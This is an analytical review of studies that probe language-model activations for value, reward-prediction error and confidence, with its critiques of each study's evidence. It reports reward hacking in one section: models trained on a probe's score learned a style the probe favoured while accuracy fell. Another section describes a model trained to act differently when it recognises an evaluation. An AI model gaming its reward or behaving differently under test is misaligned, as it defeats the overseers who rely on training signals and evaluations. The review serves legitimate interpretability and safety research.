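Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe was good at choosing among finished attempts. The 0.5B model's first attempt was right 54.9% of the time, while the attempt the probe picked out of 16 was right 67.0% of the time. The same method raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. If the program answered only when the 0.5B model's probe scored an attempt above 0.86, it answered about half the time and was right in 98% of those cases.

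Yuan and colleagues got much worse results on MATH problems. Choosing among 12 attempts from Qwen2.5-3B, their probe was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for the most common answer. They trained their probe on only 100 problems of many kinds, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe learned from thousands of attempts at one kind of puzzle. Yeung and Ramaswamy give no figure for majority voting alone, so it's unclear whether their probe would have beaten it. A program can check Countdown answers, so nobody needs a probe to select them.

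### Putting the probe into training

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried replacing the grader with the probe, using the probe's score as the entire reward for 100 steps. One run started from the model that had already had reinforcement learning. The probe's average score and the model's accuracy roughly kept pace for the first 30 steps, but by the end the score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. In another run, which started from the supervised version, the score also reached 0.99, but accuracy was already falling by step 20. When the researchers later tested only the first answer in each attempt, accuracy had fallen from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second.

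The models had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of this style, such as numbered steps and the phrase "let me". In ordinary training, 15% of attempts had at least three of them, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, every attempt had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

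*RLSR* (2025) describes a similar failure without using a probe. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model graded its own Countdown answers, and the reward it gave itself eventually diverged from the true one. Self-grading worked in other experiments in the paper, so the failure isn't inevitable.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training on the probe's score made the probe's direction causal. Before that training, steering along the direction changed accuracy by between −7 and +2 percentage points relative to a random direction, which they treat as no effect. Afterward, the difference was +8 points at one strength and −5 points at double that strength. With about 100 attempts per condition, the 8-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming independent attempts. Accuracy is also a poor test of this kind of steering, as it was in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, because steering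 could make the model accept a wrong equation without making its answers more accurate.

Two designs that kept the true grader avoided the collapse. In one, the reward was the grader's score multiplied by the probe's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. In the other, the model wrote eight answers to each problem and learned only from the four that the probe scored highest, and first-answer accuracy was 59.8%. Neither gain was statistically significant when the researchers counted one attempt per problem. They conclude that a probe is safer the less directly it shapes the training signal. Their results also fit a simpler rule, that the true grader should stay in the reward.

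They also proposed using the probe as a value function, to supply the baseline. For answer i in a group of G answers, the advantage would be

A_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} v(s_j)

where r_i is the true reward and v(s_j) is the probe's score for another answer. The baseline doesn't depend on answer i, so it leaves the average update unchanged, and raising the probe's score earns the model nothing. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code but never ran the experiment.

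Using the probe's predictions as a baseline probably wouldn't have helped much on Countdown. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and, for simplicity, wrong answers earn 0 instead of 0.1. For one of the correct answers, ordinary RLOO averages the other seven rewards to get a baseline of 1/7, or 0.14. If the probe predicts 0.95 for the other correct answer and 0.03 for each wrong one, averaging its predictions gives 0.16. This probe reads the end of the reasoning, so it requires the same seven attempts, and it estimates rewards that the grader can calculate with very little computation. A forecast made before the model starts answering could save much more work. Choi and colleagues did train with a baseline read from activations, at larger scale, and it stayed accurate as the policy changed.

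## Neurons that predict value and prediction error

Most of the probes so far read the whole activation vector, which has thousands of numbers. Xu and colleagues asked whether a small fraction of those numbers would be enough. Each "neuron" in their work is one coordinate of the hidden state, selected with a probe. Those that predict value are "value neurons", and those that predict changes in value are "dopamine neurons".

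The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes the monkey recordings that the second name comes from. At first, dopamine cells fired more when the monkey got juice. Once the monkey learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. A prediction error behaves the same way, since it is zero when an expected reward arrives and negative when it doesn't.

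Value is a single number, so a few coordinates could hold it, but a network could also spread it across all of them. Xu and colleagues cite, as motivation rather than proof, the hypothesis that networks give frequent and important features dedicated representations.

### Training the value probe

The value probe is a two-layer network that turns the activation at one token into an estimate, V. The simplest way to train it is regression on the final reward R, which compares every estimate with R:

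(R − V(s_0))² + (R − V(s_1))² + … + (R − V(s_T))²

Xu and colleagues used temporal-difference learning instead. It compares only the last estimate with the reward, and each earlier estimate with the one after it:

(γ·V(s_1) − V(s_0))² + … + (γ·V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1}))² + (R − V(s_T))²

They set γ to 0.99999, so there is almost no discounting. They chose temporal-difference learning because it makes the estimates consistent from step to step, whereas a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question.

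Minimizing the second formula literally favors estimates that change too gradually. Suppose an attempt depends on one step, which half of all attempts get right. The true value is 0.5 before the step and either 1 or 0 after it, so the squared errors are 0.25 at the step and 0 at the end. A probe that instead returns 0.75 after a correct step and 0.25 after an incorrect one has a squared error of 0.0625 at each point, which halves the total. Standard temporal-difference learning avoids this by holding the later estimate fixed while it adjusts the earlier one, but the formula doesn't show whether Xu and colleagues did the same. If they didn't, training would tend to select coordinates that change slowly, which matters for the ablations.

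### Pruning the probe to 1% of its inputs

Xu and colleagues identified value neurons by adding up the absolute weights that connect each coordinate to the probe's first layer. They removed the coordinates with the smallest totals and measured how well the remaining ones, read at the last token of the question, predicted success. In early layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned by reinforcement learning, the AUROC stayed roughly level even after they removed 99% of the coordinates. It was similarly stable for Llama, Phi and smaller Qwen models, and for coding and instruction-following tasks.

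A flat curve doesn't prove that the information is concentrated in those coordinates. If many coordinates carry overlapping information, a new probe trained on a random 1% of coordinates might do about as well, so it would be a useful comparison. The test sets are also small. Xu and colleagues trained on 80% of the data, which leaves 100 of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 for testing. If the model solves 75 of them, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a modest decline could easily go unnoticed.

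The forecasts are moderately accurate. Xu and colleagues trained a value probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500 and tested it on GSM8K, where its AUROC was 0.692. Question length alone scored 0.661, the difference-of-means method of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored 0.641, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.640. At the end of a response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but by then a probe can judge the answer instead of forecasting it.

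Temporal-difference training also doesn't rule out the fixed features that worried Xu and colleagues, because any probe can read only features of the question before the model has written anything.

### The dopamine probe

The dopamine probe predicts how much each paragraph of a solution changes the chance of success. To get the labels, Xu and colleagues stopped the model at every paragraph break, sampled several completions from there, and used the fraction that were correct as the value. At the end of the solution, the value is the actual reward. The prediction error for a paragraph is then the value after it minus the value before it. Here is an example with invented numbers and no discounting:

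| Point in the solution | Correct completions | Value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the question | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | |
| Paragraph 1 restates the problem | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Paragraph 2 finds a useful symmetry | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Paragraph 3 drops a minus sign | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Paragraph 4 fixes the slip and answers correctly | (graded) | 1.0 | +0.6 |

Xu and colleagues trained the probe only on changes larger than 0.3 in either direction, so they would drop the first paragraph here and keep the other three. The threshold removes many paragraphs that barely changed the chance of success, but some noise remains. If the true chance of success stays at 0.5, two estimates from ten completions each will differ by more than 0.3 about 12% of the time.

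The probe's input is each coordinate's average over the paragraph, after the coordinate is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the whole response. The input for an early paragraph therefore depends partly on text the model hasn't written yet.

The probe is not very accurate. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured changes was 0.281 at the best of four thresholds, averaged over all layers and three training runs. The correlation was 0.152 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.193 at 0.4. The best layers must do somewhat better than these averages.

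Even a weak signal can help choose between steps. Xu and colleagues used a dopamine probe trained on MATH500 to guide Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's search for solutions on GSM8K. Accuracy was 94.4% with the probe, 92.8% when an implicit reward model scored the steps, and 90.7% with either random choices or greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. As with early stopping, an outside program acts on the probe's output, so the gain doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal.

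A monkey's dopamine cells respond to the difference between what happens and what the monkey expected, but the probe's labels come from measured success rates, not from the model's own estimates. If the model's activations encoded a 0.9 chance of success when the true value was 0.3, finding the symmetry would raise the model's estimate only slightly, but the label would still be strongly positive. The probe might therefore detect signs of progress in the text, such as a completed derivation, rather than a difference between the model's earlier and later estimates.

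In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues selected dopamine neurons one at a time. They smoothed each coordinate's activity and computed

score = median peak in unexpected successes − median trough in unexpected failures

then took the 50 highest-scoring coordinates in each layer. They also required the first median to be positive and the second negative. But they had rescaled the activity to average zero, so nearly every coordinate has a peak above zero and a trough below it. A coordinate with large, slow swings in every response would score highly even if the swings had nothing to do with surprise. Comparing peaks in unexpected successes with peaks in unexpected failures would have been more informative.

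The main illustration, coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model, came from this procedure. In one solution it peaked when the model found a key step and again at the final result, and in another it dipped where the model made a mistake. It was also among the top 50 on a second set of mathematics problems. These examples are consistent with a prediction error, but a search of thousands of coordinates for this pattern could probably produce some good examples by chance.

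### Overlap across datasets and related models

If value neurons are a stable part of a model, probes trained on different data should select the same ones. Xu and colleagues found that the sets of neurons selected using GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC (a benchmark of science questions) overlapped more than expected by chance, and that the overlap rose sharply when they kept only the most heavily weighted neurons.

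They also compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero. With 1% of coordinates selected in each, the base model shared about 44% of its set with SimpleRL-Zoo and 45% with PPO-Zero. The two tuned models shared about 38% with each other. By chance, the figure would be about 1%. (Xu and colleagues report overlap as the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union, which gives 0.283, 0.290 and 0.236.)

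This is evidence that reinforcement learning didn't create these coordinates from nothing. If it had, we might expect the two tuned models to share more coordinates with each other than with the base model. The overlap doesn't show whether reinforcement learning strengthened the forecast, because it only measures where the selected coordinates are.

The positions may also be stable simply because of scale. Fine-tuned models inherit their coordinates from the base model, including any with unusually large values, and a probe might keep selecting those. But a probe with the same architecture, trained on next-token prediction instead of reward, selected an almost entirely different set, which is evidence against this explanation. That set's overlap with the value neurons was 0.7%, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

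### Zeroing the value neurons

In the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500, which was 75.2% with no neurons zeroed. They compared this with several other ways of choosing the 1%, including Wanda, a standard method for deciding which parts of a network to prune. The column for regression on the final reward comes from the earlier version of the paper.

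| Layer | Value neurons (temporal-difference probe) | Final-reward probe | Wanda | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 69.0% | 48.2% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 74.6% |

The neurons from the next-token probe made no difference, with an average of 76.4%. So the value neurons clearly matter to the model.

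Xu and colleagues repeated the layer-2 ablation on other benchmarks to test whether the damage was specific to reward. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC. It hardly changed on two tests of factual recall, going from 42.6% to 46.2% on PopQA and from 27.2% to 24.2% on EntityQuestions.

They also tested whether the two kinds of neuron are linked. When they zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1517 moved, and it no longer followed the prediction error. Zeroing a random 20% left its activity mostly unchanged. However, the test tracked only one coordinate, and the ablation was much larger than the 1% that had already severely impaired the smaller model's reasoning. Such a large ablation might change most coordinates in later layers, so it would help to run the same test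 on coordinates that have nothing to do with prediction error.

### Why the damage doesn't identify value

The ablations show that reasoning depends on these coordinates, but not that it depends on them because they carry value. The size of the damage is a reason to doubt that explanation. A model that lost only its estimate of how well it was doing might stop checking its work or give up at the wrong times, but it should still solve many problems on the first try. The fall to 1.2% therefore suggests that something more basic has broken. Reading the failed solutions would help, since fluent solutions with unchecked mistakes would fit a missing value estimate much better than nonsense would.

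Small sets of neurons can be critical to a model for reasons unrelated to reward. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone neurons", a small set whose removal makes a model collapse completely. Removing the same number of random neurons from any one type of component did only limited damage, and removing neurons with unusually large weights did more but still didn't cause a collapse. So although removing the value neurons also has a larger effect than removing random or large-weight neurons, that isn't enough to establish what they represent.

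The final-reward column in the table is a further problem for the value explanation. A probe trained by regression on the final reward also estimates value, so if the damage came from losing value information, removing the coordinates this probe relies on most should also have been very harmful. Removing them lowered performance by 8.8 percentage points on average, compared with 54.9 for the temporal-difference probe. Xu and colleagues concluded that temporal-difference training finds neurons that are more critical to reasoning. That may be right, but the two probes are supposed to predict the same thing and were trained differently, so the extra damage could come from some other property that temporal-difference training favors, such as steadiness from token to token.

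The factual-recall result is open to a similar objection. Factual questions also have a value, and probes trained on trivia could predict it. Damage that leaves recall intact is therefore specific to reasoning rather than to reward. It may not even be specific to reasoning, because solutions to mathematics problems are much longer than factual answers. If the ablation added a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at every token, about 39% of 500-token solutions would fail for this reason, compared with only 0.5% of five-token answers.

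Neuroscientists usually look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one task but not another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. Xu and colleagues found only half of this pattern, which could just mean that long reasoning is easier to disrupt. Even an apparent double dissociation in a language model can be unreliable. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) audits several parallels between neuroscience and language models, using models with up to 72 billion parameters. A double dissociation for language disappeared under stricter statistical controls, and a supposed code for magnitude resulted from selection bias. A linear map of the world held up in every model tested. The audit doesn't examine value neurons, but both failures are relevant to how those neurons were found and tested.

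One of the two confounds Xu and colleagues name is that probes trained on different samples of the model's answers might pick different coordinates. If so, the value neurons would partly be a product of one probe's training run. The overlap between related models was well above chance, but more than half of the selected coordinates differed, and it isn't clear how much of that was due to the models and how much to the probes.

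The other confound is that value neurons may overlap with coordinates that carry unusually large numbers. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues removed coordinates associated with several known kinds of outlier. Removing those with massive activations left accuracy at 76.0%, and the most harmful of the four controls lowered it to 65.8%, while removing value neurons lowered it to 37.0%. These outliers therefore don't seem to explain the layer-2 result. But removing value neurons did less damage in layer 2 than in the other three layers, and there is no equivalent comparison for layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%.

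Xu and colleagues write in the abstract of the current version that they have causal evidence that value neurons encode reward-related information. But in the section on the ablations, they call the evidence preliminary rather than conclusive and write that the neurons "might" be related to reward. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication (one with an analysis plan fixed in advance) that improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report what it found. They suggest steering the selected coordinates and measuring the effects on the probe's predictions and the model's performance. That would be more informative than zeroing, especially if the researchers also checked whether low values made the model backtrack.

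Neuroscientists have the same argument about brains. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that many neurons' activity varies with how much an animal values something, but dispute that their function is to encode value. So the analogy with brains can't settle the question for language models.

### Prediction errors while learning from a prompt

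A more specific result comes from a model that was learning from rewards in its prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a simple game, with the results of earlier rounds in the prompt. In each round, the model first chose left or right, which took it to one of two states but gave no reward. It then chose left or right again and received a reward. To do well, it had to learn which first choice led to the state with the better second choice. The model's weights never changed, so any learning took place in its activations.

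The 70-billion-parameter model often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed around chance. Demircan and colleagues then fitted simple learning rules to the larger model's choices. The best fit was Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of each action's value and corrects it by a fraction α of the prediction error:

Q ← Q + α·δ

If Q is 2 for an action that ends the round with a reward of 5, the error is +3, and with α = 0.5 the new estimate is 3.5. A version that ignored later rewards fitted the model's choices less well, and a rule that repeated past actions did worse than chance.

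Next they looked for the prediction error in the activations. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they expected a concept to be spread over many coordinates, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features. The best feature, in layer 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error of the fitted Q-learning rule. When they changed the game's rules midway, the feature's activation jumped along with the error.

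Setting this one feature to zero made the model play worse and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. Zeroing the feature in the same layer with the weakest correlation didn't make its choices less like a Q-learner's. When the researchers held the prediction-error feature at a strongly negative value, later features tracked values and errors less closely. The change in behavior is better evidence than a fall in accuracy alone, because it is the kind of change that losing a prediction error should produce. The control could be stronger, though, because a feature with a very weak correlation might rarely be active, and removing it would then do little whatever it represented.

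In a second task, the model read records of Q-learning agents moving around a 5×5 grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better when the records contained the true rewards than when they contained random ones. Zeroing four features that each correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agents' prediction errors made the model's predictions clearly worse, while zeroing control features made little difference.

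In the third task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of points and predicted the next point. The best feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the temporal-difference error for learning which points tend to follow which, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of surprise. Setting this feature to zero lowered prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The model may therefore have a general way of learning from sequences that it can apply to rewards, rather than a system dedicated to reward.

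Demircan and colleagues emphasize that the model had only learned to predict text, so prediction-error signals can arise without reinforcement learning. But they studied one model and trained separate autoencoders for each task, so it isn't known how general the features are. The signals also concern a different reward from the one in Xu and colleagues' experiments. In the games, the prompt includes the rewards, and the model can compare each one with those before it. A model solving a mathematics problem sees no reward while it writes, so it would have to estimate its chance of reward from its work so far.

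## A direction for being on the right track in Qwen3-8B

Jiang and colleagues also used a game with rewards in the prompt. They used it to find a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations, then tested that direction on mathematics and code, where the prompt contains no rewards. They call the direction the value axis, and they define value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals.

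### Building the axis from a guessing game

In the game, a player must rewrite a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as containing a dash or mentioning a musical instrument. The only feedback is +1 for success and −1 for failure. After a success or five failures, the player gets a new paragraph with the same rule. It works out the rule between the second and sixth paragraph, and from then on it succeeds on the first try.

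Jiang and colleagues generated 300 of these games, using 50 rules. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote the player's moves instead of Qwen3-8B, imitating Qwen's style. The researchers did this because real games were noisy and they wanted to control when the discovery happened. They then ran the transcripts through Qwen3-8B and recorded its activations.

In their example, the hidden rule is to use a dash and the first paragraph is "The weather's nice today." The player tries changing it to the past tense and gets −1. It then guesses that the rule might be a dash, adds one followed by a remark about going to the beach, and gets +1. The next paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich," which the player rewrites as "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The researchers average the activations over "and I absolutely loved it" and subtract the average over "I just ate a sandwich."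 The value axis is the average of these differences over all the games:

v = (1/|C|) · Σ_c [ (1/|T_post|)·Σ_{t∈T_post} h_t − (1/|T_pre|)·Σ_{t∈T_pre} h_t ]

C is the set of games, and h_t is the activation at token t. In the first paragraph after the discovery, T_pre and T_post are the tokens before and after the one that satisfies the rule. To score a new text, the researchers average the cosine similarity between v and the activation at each token. The score lies between −1 and 1 and isn't a probability, so it would need rescaling to serve as a baseline.

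On 25 new rules, the axis at layers 21 and 22 separated tokens before the rule was met from those after, with an AUROC above 0.95. Most of the later experiments use layer 21.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the "after" tokens come later in the paragraph whatever the rule is, so a direction that tracked position would also transfer to new rules. A more serious problem is that writing the dash need not change the expected reward. By the time the player rewrites the sandwich paragraph, it has already stated that the rule is to include a dash. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of being right about the rule and is certain to include the dash. The expected reward is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 both before and after the dash. Writing the dash completes what the player set out to do without changing how likely it is to succeed.

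Jiang and colleagues also looked at which words the direction promotes when they apply it directly to the model's output. They describe many of the top 30 as positive encouragement, including Chinese expressions for "figure out a way" and "bonus points". But the top two mean "other problems" and "omission", so the list is weak evidence of what the direction represents. The tests on mathematics and code are more useful, partly because they compare texts at similar positions.

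### What the axis tracks in mathematics and code

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 AIME problems and then asked it, "Do you think your answer is correct?" They filled in the reply themselves, and activations lay further along the axis for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the axis doesn't simply respond to the word "yes".

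The signal was also present before the model replied. The researchers sampled 100 replies to each question and counted the model as confident if more than half of the yes-or-no replies were "yes". The average score over the last ten tokens before the reply separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUROC above 0.75. The AUROC measures agreement with the model's stated confidence, not with whether its answers were right.

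The researchers also generated ten attempts at each problem and looked for phrases that signal backtracking, such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". The model backtracked in 1,584 of the 4,550 attempts. At the same distance from the start, attempts with backtracking had lower average scores than attempts without it. The score also dropped sharply just before the model backtracked.

Length may explain part of the gap between the two groups. About 83% of the attempts with backtracking reached 2,000 tokens, compared with 45% of the others, so at any given point the attempts without backtracking tended to be closer to finishing. Length explains the drop just before backtracking less easily. The drop is consistent with falling confidence in the current approach, but an accurate value estimate wouldn't necessarily fall there, because a model that detects a mistake it can fix is more likely to succeed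 than one that misses it.

For code, Jiang and colleagues took correct Python solutions to 225 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and made several degraded versions of each. They introduced logical bugs or syntax errors, shuffled the lines, or changed the variable names to single letters. They then presented each version as the model's own answer and compared the scores. The original tended to score higher than each type of degraded version. The gap was 1.05 standard deviations for shuffled lines, 0.69 for renamed variables, and smaller for bugs and syntax errors.

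This is the wrong order for an estimate of reward. Renaming a variable to a single letter doesn't change what the program does, so the obfuscated version should pass the same tests as the original. A single logical bug can make a program fail. A critic trained on test results should therefore react strongly to the bug and hardly at all to the names, but the axis reacted more to the names. Jiang and colleagues reasonably suggest that buggy programs are harder to tell apart from correct ones because they look so similar. Still, the result suggests that the score depends heavily on whether the code looks well written.

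### Steering confidence, backtracking and comments

The steering experiments tested whether changing the score changes what the model does. To test stated confidence, Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether each of 400 partly finished AIME attempts would reach the right answer. It said "yes" more often when steered toward high value and less often when steered toward low value. The effects reversed when the question was inverted. In full attempts, the model backtracked less when steered toward high value and more when steered toward low value.

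On the LeetCode problems, high value led to shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints (optional notes in Python about the kind of data a variable holds). Low value led to long programs with rambling comments. Jiang and colleagues interpret the short programs as a sign of confidence, since a programmer who is sure of a solution may feel less need to justify it.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a program that decides whether one string can be turned into another by repeatedly sorting parts of it. Without steering, the model wrote a short function with type hints. When steered toward high value, it wrote the same algorithm without the hints, and when steered toward low value, it wrote a different algorithm with a ten-line comment. In this case, steering changed how the model presented its solution but not whether the solution worked. All three programs wrongly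 reject the change from "ba" to "ab", which takes a single sort.

Jiang and colleagues don't report steering with random directions of the same size, a control that would help rule out general disruption. However, general disruption wouldn't explain why opposite pushes had opposite effects, or why inverting the question reversed the change in confidence. Steering at several layers from 20 onward, not just layer 21, also changed behavior in the expected directions.

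### Training the model to prefer a word

If the value axis tracks expected reward, training the model to favor an arbitrary behavior should raise that behavior's score. Jiang and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO uses no critic, and its objective does not include the axis.

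They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a different target word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. Training raised how often the model picked its target word from 27% to 88%. They then placed each option in the model's reply and measured its score. The target word scored highest in 21% of trials before training, about chance, and in 36.2% afterward. This rate rose for 44 of the 50 words.

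Training shifted the axis, but much less than it shifted behavior. The model nearly always picked the preferred word, yet another word had the highest score in most trials, so this score wasn't the main reason for the model's choice. Training models to avoid a word had a weaker effect, with the avoided word scoring lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

The preferred word's score rose in ordinary sentences as well as in lists. In the sentences, it rose about 25 times as much as the scores of words the model hadn't learned to prefer. The ratio is large partly because the other words' scores barely changed.

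The most surprising result came from code. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the trained models to solve the LeetCode problems using a particular word in the names of the solution and variables. When a model had been trained to prefer the word, its programs were shorter and had fewer comments and type hints. Other words made little difference. Models trained to avoid a word did the opposite, explaining more when they had to use it. On one problem, a model trained to prefer "vase" wrote no comments when it used "vase" but four lines of explanation when it used "candle".

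Jiang and colleagues suggest that the preferred word acts like steering, raising the model's sense that things are going well and making it more confident about unrelated work. That fits the earlier results, but DPO might also have linked the word to short answers, because the preferred answer in training was just that word. For the models trained to avoid a word, the rejected answer was also a single word, so this could also explain the reversal. Holding the value score fixed while the model used its preferred word would help distinguish the two explanations. If the comments still disappeared, the score wouldn't be the cause.

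### Persisting with an approach and choosing between options

In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues report that raising an option's value in the user's message doesn't make the model choose it more often. They steered the tokens of one listed option in Qwen3-8B before the preference training. The model picked that option about 38% of the time with little or no steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. Training the model to prefer a word also had almost no effect on the word's score in the user's message, where it ranked highest in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% after.

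Other directions do affect choices when researchers apply them to the options. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of tasks. They pushed one task's activations along the probe's direction and the other's against it. The probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest push against it to about 0.99 with the strongest push in its favor, while a random direction had no effect.

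Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived directions for emotions from short stories and added them to the descriptions of activities that the model was comparing. On average, the direction for "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score, a rating based on pairwise choices, by 212 points, and the direction for "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity's win rate against an equal rival would rise from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and fall to about 15% with "hostile".

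The null result doesn't count against the value axis as a value estimate. Choosing between "dolphin" and "accordion" requires an action value for each, Q(s,a), whereas deciding whether to continue with an approach requires comparing the value of the current attempt, V(s), with the expected value of starting over. When the user lists the options, the model hasn't taken any of them, so there is no attempt for V to evaluate. A critic could help if the model first tried each option, as Gao and colleagues' agent did in ALFWorld, but Qwen3-8B answers without doing so.

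Jiang and colleagues interpret the result the same way. They built a second direction, the boundary axis, by subtracting activations for the paragraph in which the player discovers the rule from activations for the next paragraph. Steering an option along this axis raised the model's rate of choosing it from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is in general, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing.

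The comparison of the two axes is imperfect. The researchers used the boundary axis at layer 19 and the value axis at layer 21, and the effect of steering an option can depend strongly on the layer. In Gilg and colleagues' experiment, the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 of Gemma, although the probe generalized best at layer 32. The boundary axis may also be closer to a change in expected reward, because the player is only guessing the rule in the discovery paragraph but has seen the guess confirmed by the next one.

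Where researchers steer may also matter. Jiang and colleagues' null result covers only steering on the text of the options. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained by steering at the last token before its answer. Their analysis attributed the effect mainly to a shift in confidence between abstaining and answering, rather than to a change in the confidence the model required to answer. A confidence signal can therefore influence a choice at the point of decision.

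### Prompts that look like evaluations

Jiang and colleagues also used the axis in situations where nobody had given the model an explicit goal. One involved Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, an open model from Nvidia. Other researchers had trained a version of it on documents about "Wood Labs", a fictional company that evaluates AI systems, and had also trained it to write Python type hints during evaluations but not in ordinary use.

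Jiang and colleagues used the same guessing game to build a new value axis for the original Nemotron. Its AUROC on new rules was about 0.8, lower than Qwen's. They then gave the original and trained versions 50 coding questions with two kinds of introduction. One mentioned access to Wood Labs but not evaluation, and the other stated that the model was in deployment. In the original model, the introduction made almost no difference to the score. In the trained version, questions with the Wood Labs introduction scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher at layer 26, before the model had written anything. Both models were given the same wording, so the wording alone can't explain the difference.

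They offer two explanations. The model may associate evaluation with reward, and so predict more reward when it recognizes a test. Or the evaluation questions may have a clearer standard of success, because the model has learned that it should write type hints there.

The second explanation fits another of their results. They used Qwen3-8B to score about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In the highest-scoring quarter, 33% of prompts asked the model to extract information from a supplied text, compared with none in the lowest-scoring quarter. Open-ended and politically sensitive prompts tended to score lower. One of the lowest-scoring prompts asked for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*, which should be easy for a language model. The many acceptable ways to write that paragraph could explain the low score better than a low chance of success would.

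The Nemotron result also shows why a high score doesn't have a fixed effect on behavior. Steering Qwen3-8B toward high value made it write fewer type hints, whereas the Nemotron model had learned to write more of them on the prompts that scored higher. The models and situations differ, but what the Nemotron model had learned about a particular situation evidently mattered more than any general tendency for high value to shorten code.

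After supervised fine-tuning on one benchmark, Qwen3-8B had higher scores on answers to new questions from that benchmark, but not on answers from a different mathematics benchmark. This result is similarly ambiguous, because the model may have become more confident in a subject it had practiced or more familiar with how the answers were written.

### Confidence, expected reward and where the axis comes from

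Most of these results could come from a direction for confidence that has no special connection to reward. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, built such a direction without using rewards. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Whenever a model proposed an answer partway through its reasoning, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones.

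In about 87% of attempts, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but they proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping. Steering toward high confidence at one of these proposals lowered the probability that the next word would begin a reconsideration by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model, and steering toward low confidence raised it by 0.36 to 0.42. So a direction built from stated confidence alone reproduces two of the value axis's main effects, those on confidence and backtracking.

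Cheng and colleagues also built a direction from the difference between the proposals the model stopped after and its earlier ones. Steering with this direction changed backtracking about as much as steering with the confidence direction, but barely affected stated confidence. Confidence ratings under positive and negative steering differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. Changing whether a model backtracks therefore doesn't require changing how confident it is, so an effect on backtracking is weak evidence that a direction represents value.

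More confidence also isn't always useful. Mildly steering the models toward confidence from the start of each attempt made their answers 8% to 20% shorter, but one model's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Its accuracy mostly recovered when the researchers waited 5,000 tokens before steering, so some of the reconsidering early in an attempt evidently helps.

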